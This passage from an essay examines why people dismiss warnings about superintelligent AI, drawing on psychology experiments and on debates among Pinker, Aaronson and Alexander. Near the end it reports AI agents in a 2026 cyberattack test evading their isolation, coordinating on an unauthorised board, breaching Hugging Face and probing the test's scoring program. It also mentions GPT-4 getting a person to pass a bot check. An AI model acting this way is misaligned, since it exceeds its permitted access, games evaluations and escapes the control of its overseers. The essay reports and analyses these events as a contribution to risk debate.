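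The finding explains less of the dismissal than it might seem to. Even a person who thinks only about immediate deaths has reason to worry about 8 billion of them. In a separate study by the same team, 78% of Americans called human extinction bad, and on average they felt strongly that it needs preventing. Parfit's point helps explain why people might not rank the danger of extinction far above that of a terrible war or pandemic. Disagreeing with him isn't clearly an error either, since philosophers dispute how much the loss of future people matters.

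A stricter test is to correct the supposed error and see whether people change their priorities. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues tried this in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), which covered extinction in general, with AI as one of several examples. In their first survey, the median American gave humanity a 5% chance of going extinct within a century, but said the chance would have to be 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%.

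In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them how likely the death of a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. They hoped this would make people notice how much larger the stakes of extinction are, and it did. The median answer to the same question about extinction was 9.5% among those who had first considered the city and 20% among the others. Everyone then rated, on a scale from −3 to +3, whether limited resources should go to extinction risks or to present needs such as health care and education. The average was 0.64 for those who had considered the city and 0.54 for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

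In another experiment, people spent ten to fifteen minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. They had the same priorities as people without the training and gave extinction a lower median probability, 5% instead of 12%.

Correcting scope neglect did not raise the priority people gave to extinction, which suggests that scope neglect is not the main reason the priority is low. However, one short session may not be enough to change anyone's view of what governments should pay for. Priorities also depended on how the question was asked. In one survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, but when another sample ranked it among eight issues, it came below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people may want to relieve present suffering first. A charity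 director with that preference might buy malaria nets even if they knew exactly how many lives extinction would take.

### The smoke-filled room

In the late 1960s, Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% left to report it. When three students sat together, somebody reported the smoke in three of the eight groups (38%). Of the students who each sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it. If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one of them would have done so in 98% of the groups.

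Psychologists usually explain this partly by pluralistic ignorance. People don't want to look panicky over nothing, so they stay calm while glancing at the others, and they take the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. People also feel less responsible when they share the responsibility. In a related experiment, 85% of people helped a student who seemed to be having an epileptic seizure when they thought they were the only witness, but only 31% did when they thought they were one of five witnesses.

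AI researchers may have been in a similar position. Critch recalls that as late as 2018, getting academics to agree on any acknowledgement of existential risk from AI was "like pulling teeth" because they were afraid of looking weird. The same fear could explain why Michie's respondents did so little about a risk that many took seriously.

Later research supports the smoke-room result for dangers that are hard to recognise. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, a review of research on how people respond to fires, describes studies of cinema evacuations in which seeing others stay seated could keep people from leaving. It also mentions a study in which experts relied less than untrained people on what others told them, so the effect may be weaker among scientists.

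On the other hand, Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular beliefs, describes a study of video footage of real conflicts in public places. Someone intervened about 90% of the time, and this was most likely when the most bystanders were present. This seriously limits the general claim that crowds do nothing. But a larger crowd contains more people who could intervene, and a fight is easier to recognize than a fire when the smoke might be steam. Superintelligence is more like the smoke, because even experts disagree about whether there is a danger.

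### The missing fire alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses the smoke-filled room to make an argument about deferral. Yudkowsky noted that people leave a building when the alarm rings, even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire. He concluded that the alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to react. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

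Yudkowsky predicted that there would never be an alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of task, because people would always be able to argue about the signs. People who say it is too early to work on the danger are relying on some later event to tell them when to start. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted Yudkowsky's conclusion that such people will not act "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

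Some of his evidence came from the history of technology. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he oversaw one. People outside the leading project know less than its members, so they find out even later that a breakthrough is close. Researchers also tend to judge a problem by how hard it is with their present tools, even though in AI a student may do in a week what the whole field could barely manage five years earlier.

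Yudkowsky also described a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave hesitant answers. One said AI would not score 80% or 90% on a language test where the best score was then between 50% and 60%. Within months, a new result reached about 70%. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel's confidence that AGI was far off did not come from any model of how the field would progress.

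Wright and Fermi are one-sided examples, since they are famous for succeeding soon afterwards. Some of the people Michie surveyed made the opposite mistake and expected human-level machines much too soon. Yudkowsky accepted that "fifty years" is sometimes right, but argued that the future looks the same to the forecaster whether the invention is fifty years away or two. That is a reason to be very uncertain about when AGI will arrive, but it isn't a reason to expect it soon.

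Warning signs seem much clearer after a disaster. Kamin and Rachlinski gave people the facts that a city had when it decided not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge, and 76% thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Another group also learned that the flood had happened, and 57% of them thought it had been likely enough to make the city negligent. Telling people to avoid hindsight made no difference. Early warnings about AI may likewise seem more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time, and a decisive sign may be harder to recognise when it comes than people expect.

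Grace (2021), who also led the AI Impacts surveys, disputed the comparison with fire alarms. According to a reader's summary in *Beyond fire alarms*, a discussion of her essay, people often ignore real alarms. In one experiment, participants kept filling out questionnaires while the alarm rang, often because they assumed someone would lead them out if it mattered. Grace agreed that people tend to be less cautious when others are watching, but thought the fear of looking scared was only part of the reason. If she is right, the lack of a single alarm matters less than Yudkowsky believed.

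The record since 2017 is mixed. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explanatory web page, lists achievements that people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at chess and Go, passing the Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI systems achieved all of these without persuading most people that AGI was close. Yet in 2023 a one-sentence statement on extinction from AI made the fear respectable, though no single undeniable event had prompted the change. Yudkowsky had allowed for some such change, but only "very soon before the end", and nobody yet knows whether 2023 fits that description.

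### Growth by doubling

Even someone who watches AI closely may misjudge how fast it is improving. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people series of numbers that grew by a constant factor and asked them to continue the series by intuition. Often, two-thirds of the participants gave an answer less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

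Suppose an AI system can do jobs that take a person one hour, and the length of job it can handle doubles every six months. A user who has just seen it improve from half an hour to an hour might expect it to gain another half hour every six months and reach six hours after five years. But five years contain ten doublings, which would bring it to 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The two forecasts differ by only half an hour after the first six months, so the user would hardly notice the mistake until it had become very large.

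People make this error outside the laboratory too. In March 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans thought coronavirus cases were growing by a steady amount. Teaching people to avoid the error made them more supportive of social distancing. Coleman and colleagues could not change what people wanted done about extinction by correcting a bias.

Neither experiment was about AI, and in both the researchers knew the growth was exponential. With AI, people disagree about whether it is. Someone who expects the doubling to stop because developers will run out of data or money may be wrong, but has not made the mistake Wagenaar and Sagaria described. People are just as often overconfident about technology, as Herbert Simon was about chess.

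### Deferral and the limits of the explanation

These errors best explain why people put off dealing with the danger. Someone who underestimates exponential growth will place the danger too far in the future, and someone waiting for others to react has no set date to start. This description fits the researchers who met on Lake Como and put off the dangers they had just listed. The fear of looking foolish can also explain why people keep quiet after others have ridiculed a warning, but not why anyone ridiculed it in the first place.

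Availability might explain why the chemist compares a computer to her dishwasher, since she has never seen a machine do anything like a takeover, but it does not explain why Samuel argued in print that a machine has no will. Yudkowsky told readers to show that an opponent had the facts wrong before diagnosing a bias, because people who learn about biases are tempted to find them only in those who disagree. He had needed this advice himself, having once put a 90% chance on somebody developing artificial intelligence between 2005 and 2025, most probably around 2018. By the time he wrote the chapter, he considered this forecast "complete gibberish".

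## Second explanation: people assume that humans stay at the top

Most of the errors in the first explanation could also affect how people judge an asteroid or a pandemic. The second explanation is specific to intelligence. People treat the human mind as the top of the scale, which is a form of anthropocentrism (making humans the measure of everything else). Someone who does this can understand "smarter than us" in only two ways. They may picture a very clever person, like a chess champion or a physics professor, and such people seldom have much power. Or they may picture a god who knows everything, and dismiss the warning as fantasy. Either way, they never consider a machine that outdoes people as thoroughly as people outdo chimpanzees.

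People accept that machines can beat them at arithmetic, and many of the Americans whom Zhang and Dafoe surveyed in 2018 expected machines to outdo a typical worker within a decade. So if people assume that humans will stay on top, they must be assuming that the best human minds will stay ahead of machines, or that humans will stay in charge, however capable machines become. This assumption could cause disbelief, and also ridicule, because a claim that contradicts something people find obvious sounds silly to them. It doesn't explain deferral and low priority well, since the minister's adviser and the charity director both accept that humans might not stay on top.

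### Turing's two explanations

Turing (1950) proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, and in the same paper he answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. The first two concerned humanity's rank. According to the theological objection, people think with an immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but to no animal or machine. Turing did not believe this, but he replied that even if it were true, an all-powerful God could give a soul to an elephant, presumably along with a better brain, and could do the same for a machine.

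Turing called the second objection "heads in the sand". It holds that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so "Let us hope and believe that they cannot do so." Few people put it so openly, he wrote, but most who think about the subject feel it. They like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would prefer this to be a necessary truth, because then humans could never lose their "commanding position". He thought this feeling helped make the theological objection popular, and guessed that it was strongest in "intellectual people", who value thinking more than others do and base their belief in human superiority on it. He did not consider the objection substantial enough to refute, and suggested consoling those who held it, perhaps with the transmigration of souls.

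Turing gave no evidence for his guess about intellectuals. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar complaint about his fellow academics, writing that people keep naming some missing ingredient, such as "semantics", that puts the end of "human intellectual dominance" conveniently far away. He also suggested a more respectable cause, that his colleagues had learned from the field's broken promises to expect disappointment. Turing, Wiener, Good and Hawking all gave the warning even though they valued thinking as much as anyone.

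Turing's second explanation, which doesn't involve wounded pride, was that people generalise from the machines they know. People told him that a machine would never be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love, learn from experience or do anything really new. He thought they had seen thousands of machines, all of them ugly and each useful for one narrow purpose, and had concluded that machines have to be like that. Similarly, he wrote, most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

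If people dismissed the warnings because they were generalising from bad machines, the first explanation predicts that they will change their minds when they meet a better one. The second explanation predicts that they will look for another reason why humans are still ahead, because they are defending the belief that humans stay at the top.

### After a machine passes the test

Computer scientists have long complained that people do the second of these. Around 1970 one of them, Larry Tesler, defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess is the usual example. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat every human player. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. After Deep Blue, a machine IBM had built only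 to play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, people stopped regarding chess as proof of intelligence.

Deep Blue's victory was good evidence that a machine could play superb chess without being able to do anything else, so people were right to change the test for intelligence. Changing the test is more suspicious when someone does it every time and never names a result that would satisfy them. Whether a machine passes is also irrelevant to how dangerous it is, because a program that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not people call it intelligent.

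In 2023, two psychologists, Santoro and Monin, published five studies of a related habit, with 5,111 participants. They first asked people to rate how capable humans and AI were on 20 human traits. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, respondents rated humans as more capable on all 20. The gap was small for "shared" traits, such as using logic or language, and large for "distinctive" ones, such as having a personality. This is the most direct evidence that people rank humans above AI in every area. However, the question was about AI at the time, so the answers can't show whether people think humans will always rank first.

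In the main experiment, Santoro and Monin had about 800 people read one of two articles, "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or a piece about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 traits was to being human. The people who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctive traits, including personality, morality and relationships.

So the readers defended human uniqueness by putting more weight on traits that AI lacked, rather than by denying what AI could do. Someone who does this can accept every fact about a machine's abilities and still feel that people are on top, because people can love their children and the machine can't. That is a reasonable view of what is valuable about being human, but it offers no protection, because a machine doesn't need a personality or a conscience to take control of a power grid. Santoro and Monin did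 not ask their participants about such dangers, so we don't know whether the readers also became less worried. The researchers also left open whether people will keep finding new differences as AI improves or will stop feeling the need to.

Some machines can make people think less of humans. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines seemed to have social and emotional skills, people judged actual humans to be less human and became more willing to accept mistreatment of them. The effect reversed for machines with extreme abilities that no human has, which led people to see other people as more human, according to a summary by the London School of Economics (LSE). If this also holds for superintelligence, people may feel more special the more alien a machine's abilities are.

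### Whether a threat produces denial or alarm

Turing's first explanation requires people to feel threatened. Psychologists distinguish realistic threats, to jobs, safety or resources, from identity threats, to whatever makes humans special. In 2016 Kumar Yogeeswaran and colleagues showed people a video of either an android that looked almost exactly like a person or a human-shaped robot that was obviously a machine. They told some viewers that new robots could outperform humans at various physical and mental tasks. Among those viewers, people who saw the android rated it as a greater threat, both to jobs and safety and to human uniqueness, and supported robotics research less than people who saw the other robot. Among viewers who were told nothing about the robots' abilities, the two seemed about equally threatening.

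In a 2017 experiment, Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler studied how people react to a machine's apparent mind rather than its face. They had 92 people watch two characters have an emotional conversation in virtual reality. Everyone saw the same scene, but Stein and Ohler varied whether they told viewers that the characters were controlled by people or computers, and whether they said the characters followed a script. Viewers found the scene eeriest when they believed that the characters were AI systems acting on their own. Stein and Ohler suggested that sophisticated machines challenge humanity's place as the "pride of creation".

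The largest of these studies is *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities* (Grundke, Appel and Stein, 2024). Participants read a short text that described a robot called Ellix either as a tool that followed its programming or as able to think and feel for itself. They then rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Sample | Participants | Eeriness of the tool robot | Eeriness of the robot with a mind |
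|---|---|---|---|
| German speakers, mostly young | 391 | 1.91 | 3.38 |
| Americans of varied age, sex and ethnicity | 617 | 2.40 | 3.78 |

These differences are large by the standards of psychology, but the robot with a mind still scored below the middle of the scale in both countries, so the average reader was uneasy rather than horrified. Ellix had both thoughts and feelings, so the experiment can't show which bothered people. Its mind was also like a human's rather than superior to one.

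Grundke and colleagues also tested an idea close to Turing's remark about theology. They expected people who believe strongly in a single God, and who may therefore regard humans as a separate and higher creation, to find a robot with a mind especially eerie. Religious Germans found both robots slightly eerier than other Germans did, but the difference in eeriness between the two robots was no larger for them. Among the Americans, who were more religious on average, religion made no significant difference. This is evidence against the idea that belief in humanity's special creation makes thinking machines disturbing, at least for robots that people only read about.

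Enthusiasm for technology did matter. Germans with little interest in technical systems rated the robot with a mind about two points eerier than the tool, while those with a lot of interest rated it only one point eerier. Americans showed a similar but smaller difference. The people who build AI may be among the least likely to feel this unease, and if unease helps people take a warning seriously, they may be less likely to do so.

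The three studies measured feelings of threat, eeriness and support for research. They found aversion, but they don't show that a threat makes people deny a danger. Someone averse to thinking machines might refuse to believe in them, but might also want somebody to stop them. The lower support for robotics research that Yogeeswaran and colleagues found is closer to alarm than to denial. To test Turing's idea, researchers would have to make some people feel that machines threaten human uniqueness, then ask everyone how likely machines are to surpass humans. If Turing was right, the threatened group would give lower estimates.

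Hofstadter's case also suggests that dislike and alarm go together. In 2022 he joined an email discussion about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. He was more struck by the model's blunders than by its abilities, but he also said that he was terrified of how powerful such systems would become, according to Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. Hofstadter had written admiringly about the human mind for decades, so he is the kind of intellectual Turing had in mind, yet he did not dismiss the prospect of powerful AI.

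### The village idiot, Einstein and the gorilla

People could also overlook superintelligence without feeling threatened, because they misjudge the scale of intelligence. In a chapter published in 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that people place the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of that scale. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the two men would be almost side by side, since they have nearly the same brain. Bostrom made a similar comparison in *Superintelligence*. If they are right, an AI that improves at a steady pace will look stupid for years, then match the village idiot, and pass Einstein soon afterwards. People who expect a large gap between the two would think they had plenty of time.

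Nothing known about physics or computing limits intelligence to the level of the cleverest human. The human brain evolved to run on about 20 watts, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. A company building a data centre doesn't have to work within those constraints.

But Yudkowsky's picture cannot show how far apart the two men are for a machine, because the distance depends on the units, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence. The picture fits mathematics far better than it fits chess, because machines crossed the human range much faster in mathematics. A computer first entered human chess tournaments in 1967, playing like a weak club player, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov thirty years later. In mathematics, GPT-3 could fail to work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then one more. Six years after GPT-3's release, OpenAI claimed that one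 of its unreleased models had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

Stuart Russell makes the argument about power more directly. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he points out that gorillas and humans share ancestors, and that gorillas now survive only if people let them. He uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans could keep control alongside much more intelligent machines. People didn't need to hate gorillas to endanger them, because they wanted timber, farmland and minerals from the places where gorillas lived. The comparison also counters the idea that humans will stay on top because they always have been, since a gorilla could once have reasoned the same way about its forest.

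The comparison with gorillas is weakest on how the stronger party came about. People can design AI systems, test them in a laboratory and decide when to release them, which gorillas could not do with humans. But testing helps only if a system behaves the same way afterwards. Humans also evolved to want food, territory and children, and so were bound to compete with other animals, whereas an AI system will pursue these things only if its training gives it some reason to. An unarmed person alone is no match for a gorilla, and people prevailed because they could talk, cooperate and build on what earlier generations had learned. AI systems can also cooperate and build on earlier learning, so a test of one model on its own may be a poor guide to what thousands of copies could do.

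### The case against a single scale

Several well-known critics reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people could not do. Kelly compared the scale to an idea biologists have given up, the ladder of creation, which put worms near the bottom and humans near the top. He expected engineers to build many kinds of mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others.

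François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued the same year that a mind can't be intelligent apart from its body and surroundings. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He also argued that people owe most of their abilities to language, books and tools, which billions of others produced, so a brilliant machine couldn't design its superior alone any more than a brilliant person could. Science already improves itself, he added, because discoveries lead to better instruments, yet it advances at a fairly steady rate because new discoveries get harder to make. This is a serious argument against an intelligence explosion, but it has less force against machines that surpass people gradually, especially since developers train today's systems on much of what those billions of people wrote.

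Pinker, the third critic, calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets" in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. Each gadget holds knowledge about how to pursue some goal in some area. People have gadgets for finding food and winning friends. Computers can have gadgets for recognising faces, and others for simulating the climate, which people can't do. He therefore considers it nonsensical to ask when AI will "exceed human-level intelligence". Knowledge also takes time to gather, because scientists have to test explanations against the world in real time, and a faster computer does not shorten a clinical trial.

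Pinker's complaint about "alpha-male psychology" is that people are anthropomorphizing AI, or ascribing human motives to something that isn't human. Natural selection is competitive, so human reasoning comes with a desire to dominate rivals and collect resources. Pinker thinks people who fear a machine takeover have mistaken this accident of human history for a property of intelligence. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) approvingly quoted a passage in which he called such discussions "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and real AI.

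If these critics describe their own views accurately, the second explanation does not fit them. Kelly can't be assuming that humans are at the top of a ladder, because he says there is no ladder. Pinker agrees that machines solve problems people can't. The explanation may fit listeners who have never thought about the question, but not the warning's most careful critics.

Their charge of anthropomorphism applies to some versions of the warning, including Wiener's story of the Greek slaves, but not to Bostrom's paper-clip machine, which has no urge to dominate anyone. Pinker also calls the paper-clip story self-refuting, because it needs a machine clever enough to turn all matter into paper clips but too stupid to see that nobody wanted this. His own distinction between being smart and wanting something undermines this objection. A machine could understand what people wanted and still pursue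 the goal its training had given it, just as people understand that evolution shaped sex for reproduction and use contraception anyway.

### Pinker's debates with Aaronson and Alexander

In the 2022 exchange on Aaronson's blog, Pinker defined intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment, and inferred that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. For example, a strategy that is clever for a basketball team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose. He expected "just better and better gadgets" rather than a superintelligence, and saw no reason to care whether the best car driver would also make a good babysitter.

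Aaronson admitted that he could not define superintelligence either, but thought he could give an example. He imagined a simulation of Einstein's brain that ran a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics known in 1904, it would discover special relativity in hours and general relativity a few days later. If engineers added other geniuses and let thousands of copies work together, these machines would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth. Anyone who agrees that a brain is a kind of computer has to accept that this is possible in principle, so whether anyone can build something like it is an engineering question rather than a philosophical one.

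Pinker answered that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein had been wrong about quantum physics and had thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and a faster Einstein would have made the same mistakes sooner. Pinker added that there are so many possible theories that searching them a thousand times faster would hardly help. Aaronson replied that the simulation would have Einstein's talent for knowing where to look as well as the extra speed. Pinker's point about experiments is stronger, because a thousand sped-up Einsteins would still have to wait for a particle accelerator. But it matters less for the skills that would help a machine escape human control, because a program can test software in seconds and can persuade somebody to share a password without a physical experiment.

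In September 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who had taken part in the 2022 emails, challenged Pinker to a public debate about the danger. Pinker declined and published an open letter repeating his objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity. Alexander replied that the warning needs only a common-sense comparison. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that a later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that eventually a model will be more intelligent than people. He accepted that progress will level off eventually, but saw no good argument that it will do so just below the human level.

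Alexander also argued that mental abilities tend to rise and fall together. People who do well on one kind of test usually do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. He cited research that found similar patterns in rats and other primates, and a study of language models by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which, by his account, one factor explained about 80% of the variation in scores. Some of his evidence is weaker than he suggested. He cited MacLean and colleagues as evidence of a general factor across species, but their best-known study, from 2014, tested only self-control. Developers also try to improve each new model at many tasks at once, which would make the scores rise together even if the skills were separate.

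Pinker had accepted *g* in 2022, comparing it to horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how a car moves. The comparison describes well what *g* leaves out, but a person can use horsepower to predict which of two cars will win a race without knowing anything about engines. People who warn about superintelligence use intelligence in the same way, to predict that some machine will outperform people without claiming that anyone understands how.

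Alexander argues that words like "big" and "smart" are vague in close cases but perfectly clear in extreme ones. He illustrates this with a 2017 spoof paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which pretends to prove that no machine could ever be bigger than a human. The paper claims that "bigger" is meaningless because size has many dimensions. A snake, for example, is longer than a person but much thinner. Yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person by any measure that matters. Alexander grants that today's AI is still a close case, better than people at some things and worse at others, but he expects continued progress to make it better than people even at its weakest subjects.

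The joke is an answer to the claim that "smarter than humans" could never mean anything, but it can't show that AI will become the cruise ship and not the snake. That depends on whether AI's weakest skills keep improving. AI could also be dangerous without being better than people at everything. A machine that was much better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers could take control even if it was very bad at folding laundry. Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy similarly write that even if intelligence is a messy collection of shortcuts for different tasks, as some people think, a machine that had mastered all of people's shortcuts would clearly be dangerous.

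Pinker has a poor record on language models. In 2022 he wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or draft legal briefs, except to show off the program, and doubted that larger models would stop making silly blunders. In 2023, Alexander recalls, Pinker pointed to models that could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Language models now do a great deal of office work, and a single model can translate, write programs and prove theorems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a separate gadget for each task. The model might still contain many gadgets, but people who buy it, or have to control it, get them all together.

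Pinker has acknowledged part of this. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese press report on his open letter, he admitted he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release them so recklessly. He still thought people exaggerated the risk of extinction, which Alexander puts at 20%. But he took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, and wanted independent oversight and human control of AI. Alexander also wants an international agreement to slow AI down.

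## Third explanation: people underestimate a mind without a body

People learn early to fear things with bodies, such as large dogs and fast cars. According to the third explanation, they therefore underestimate disembodied AI, which is software without a robot body. Someone can accept that a machine may become far more intelligent than people and still see no danger in a program on a computer in a locked building, because it seems unable to hurt anybody and easy to turn off if it misbehaves.

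Barack Obama's joke about the power cord is a good example. He made it at the White House in a conversation with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, and Scott Dadich, the editor of *Wired*, which published the interview online on 12 October 2016, according to MIT News. Dadich had asked about Musk's and Bostrom's fears. Ito said general AI would need a dozen or two breakthroughs, so people could watch for them. Obama laughed and replied, "And you just have to have somebody close to the power cord," according to an excerpt reprinted by the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford. When you see it about to happen, he added, "you gotta yank that electricity out of the wall, man."

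Obama did think software could be dangerous. In his previous answer he had imagined one program that could bring down the stock market and another that could work out how to launch nuclear missiles. He had told his national security team to worry about hostile people breaking into computer systems, and not to worry as much yet about machines taking over the world.

News pictures may strengthen the link between danger and bodies. *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that an AI agent had attacked the company Hugging Face, and its picture showed a robot's hand typing on a laptop, although software doesn't need a hand to type. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, about the same attack, has a picture whose file name includes "ai-agent-robot". But two examples aren't enough to establish how common such pictures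 are, and editors have a practical reason to choose them, since readers learn very little from a photograph of a server. Pictures of robots may also frighten more readers than they reassure.

People who talk about pulling the plug may believe that a system without a body can't be truly intelligent, that it can't act on the world, or that people can always switch it off. Obama plainly thought that software could act on the world, and joked that people could stop it. A roboticist might instead think that intelligence requires a body but that a clever enough robot would be very hard to stop. Each belief has its own arguments, so refuting one doesn't refute the others.

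### Whether intelligence needs a body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people get through most of life by skill rather than by following rules. A carpenter doesn't calculate how hard to hit a nail. He also argued that people know what matters in a situation because they have bodies that get tired, hungry and hurt. AI researchers at the time were trying to write down human knowledge as facts and rules, and Dreyfus thought they would never finish, because every rule needs further rules to say when it applies.

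Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made a similar case from evolution in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). Evolution took more than three billion years to produce animals that could move and sense their surroundings well. It took only a small fraction of that time to get from there to language and expert knowledge. Brooks inferred that moving and sensing are the hard part of intelligence and that reasoning is fairly simple once an animal can do both. He built insect-like robots that reacted directly to their surroundings without using a stored description of the world.

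In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed four fallacies of AI research, including the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. She cited research suggesting that people's thinking depends on how they perceive, move and feel. She therefore doubted that anyone could separate a "pure" intelligence from the rest. Her objection applies directly to some warnings about superintelligence, which describe a machine that plans brilliantly but lacks human common sense.

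LeCun's objection concerns experience more than bodies. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the eyes send the brain about two million bytes a second. That comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as the text that developers use to train a large language model. The child has learned from this data that a dropped cup falls and that a toy behind a cushion still exists. LeCun thinks AI will have to learn such things from video or something like it, because text leaves too much out. A program in a data centre can learn from video, so if he is right, AI needs better training data but not necessarily a robot body.

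The results of 2025 and 2026 count against the strongest versions of this argument. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In 2026 OpenAI made its claim about the Navier–Stokes equations. None of these systems had a body, so a machine evidently doesn't need one to do difficult mathematics. Developers have also produced these abilities in roughly the opposite order to evolution, building machines that could prove theorems before they built ones that could do housework. That order is consistent with Brooks's view that housework was the hard part.

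The same results leave much of the argument intact. Language models learned from text written by people with bodies, so a model's good advice about hot pans draws on the experience of people who burned their fingers. A competition problem also comes with all the relevant information and a clear test of success, which Dreyfus complained everyday life does not provide. He could even claim some credit, because today's systems learn from examples, which is closer to his account of skill than to the rule-based programs he attacked.

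However, Hubert Dreyfus's argument is less reassuring than it sounds. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart wrote that a network learning from examples would draw the same conclusions as people only if it shared their needs, desires and emotions and had a human-like body. If they were right, a capable system without a body will sometimes understand an instruction in a way that no person would. Wiener and Russell warned about something very similar. Sceptics could use Mitchell's point to reply that a system so unlike people would also lack the common sense to achieve much. How much it would need to achieve to be dangerous depends on what software can do to the world outside its own computer.

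### How software reaches the world

A program produces only signals, but powerful people also act mostly by sending messages. A president who orders an air strike doesn't fly the plane, and a chief executive can close a factory on another continent with an email. Other people and machines do the physical work, so a sceptic who says that signals can't directly hurt anyone hasn't shown that a program is harmless.

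Software can pay for that work. A system with access to a bank account can rent computers, order goods and hire people who never meet their employer, as GPT-4 did on a very small scale when it got a person to pass a check for bots. Software can also reach machines connected to a network. In December 2015, hackers broke into the computers of Ukrainian power companies and cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers. Those hackers were people, but what they did to the grid from a distance, they did by sending signals that would have had the same effect if software had sent them.

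In a similar incident in July 2026, AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) says roughly 700 of them found a way to communicate and pursued goals they could not have achieved individually.

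OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, so the attack fits the part of the warning about badly stated goals better than stories about machines that hate people.

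The attack showed that software without a body can act outside its own computer. However, the agents were already taking part in a hacking test, so they had the skills and a reason to look for a way in, and getting into one company's computers is a very long way from taking control of a country. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* presents this as the writer's personal view.

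A system that can't do something itself can also ask a person to do it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donation result is more impressive, because people can say they have changed their minds without giving anything up.

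Somebody who donates after a pleasant conversation might still refuse to break the law for a stranger, and an employee can ask a colleague before opening a locked door. But a program can hold many conversations at once. If it contacted a million people and only one in 10,000 agreed to help, it would have a hundred helpers.

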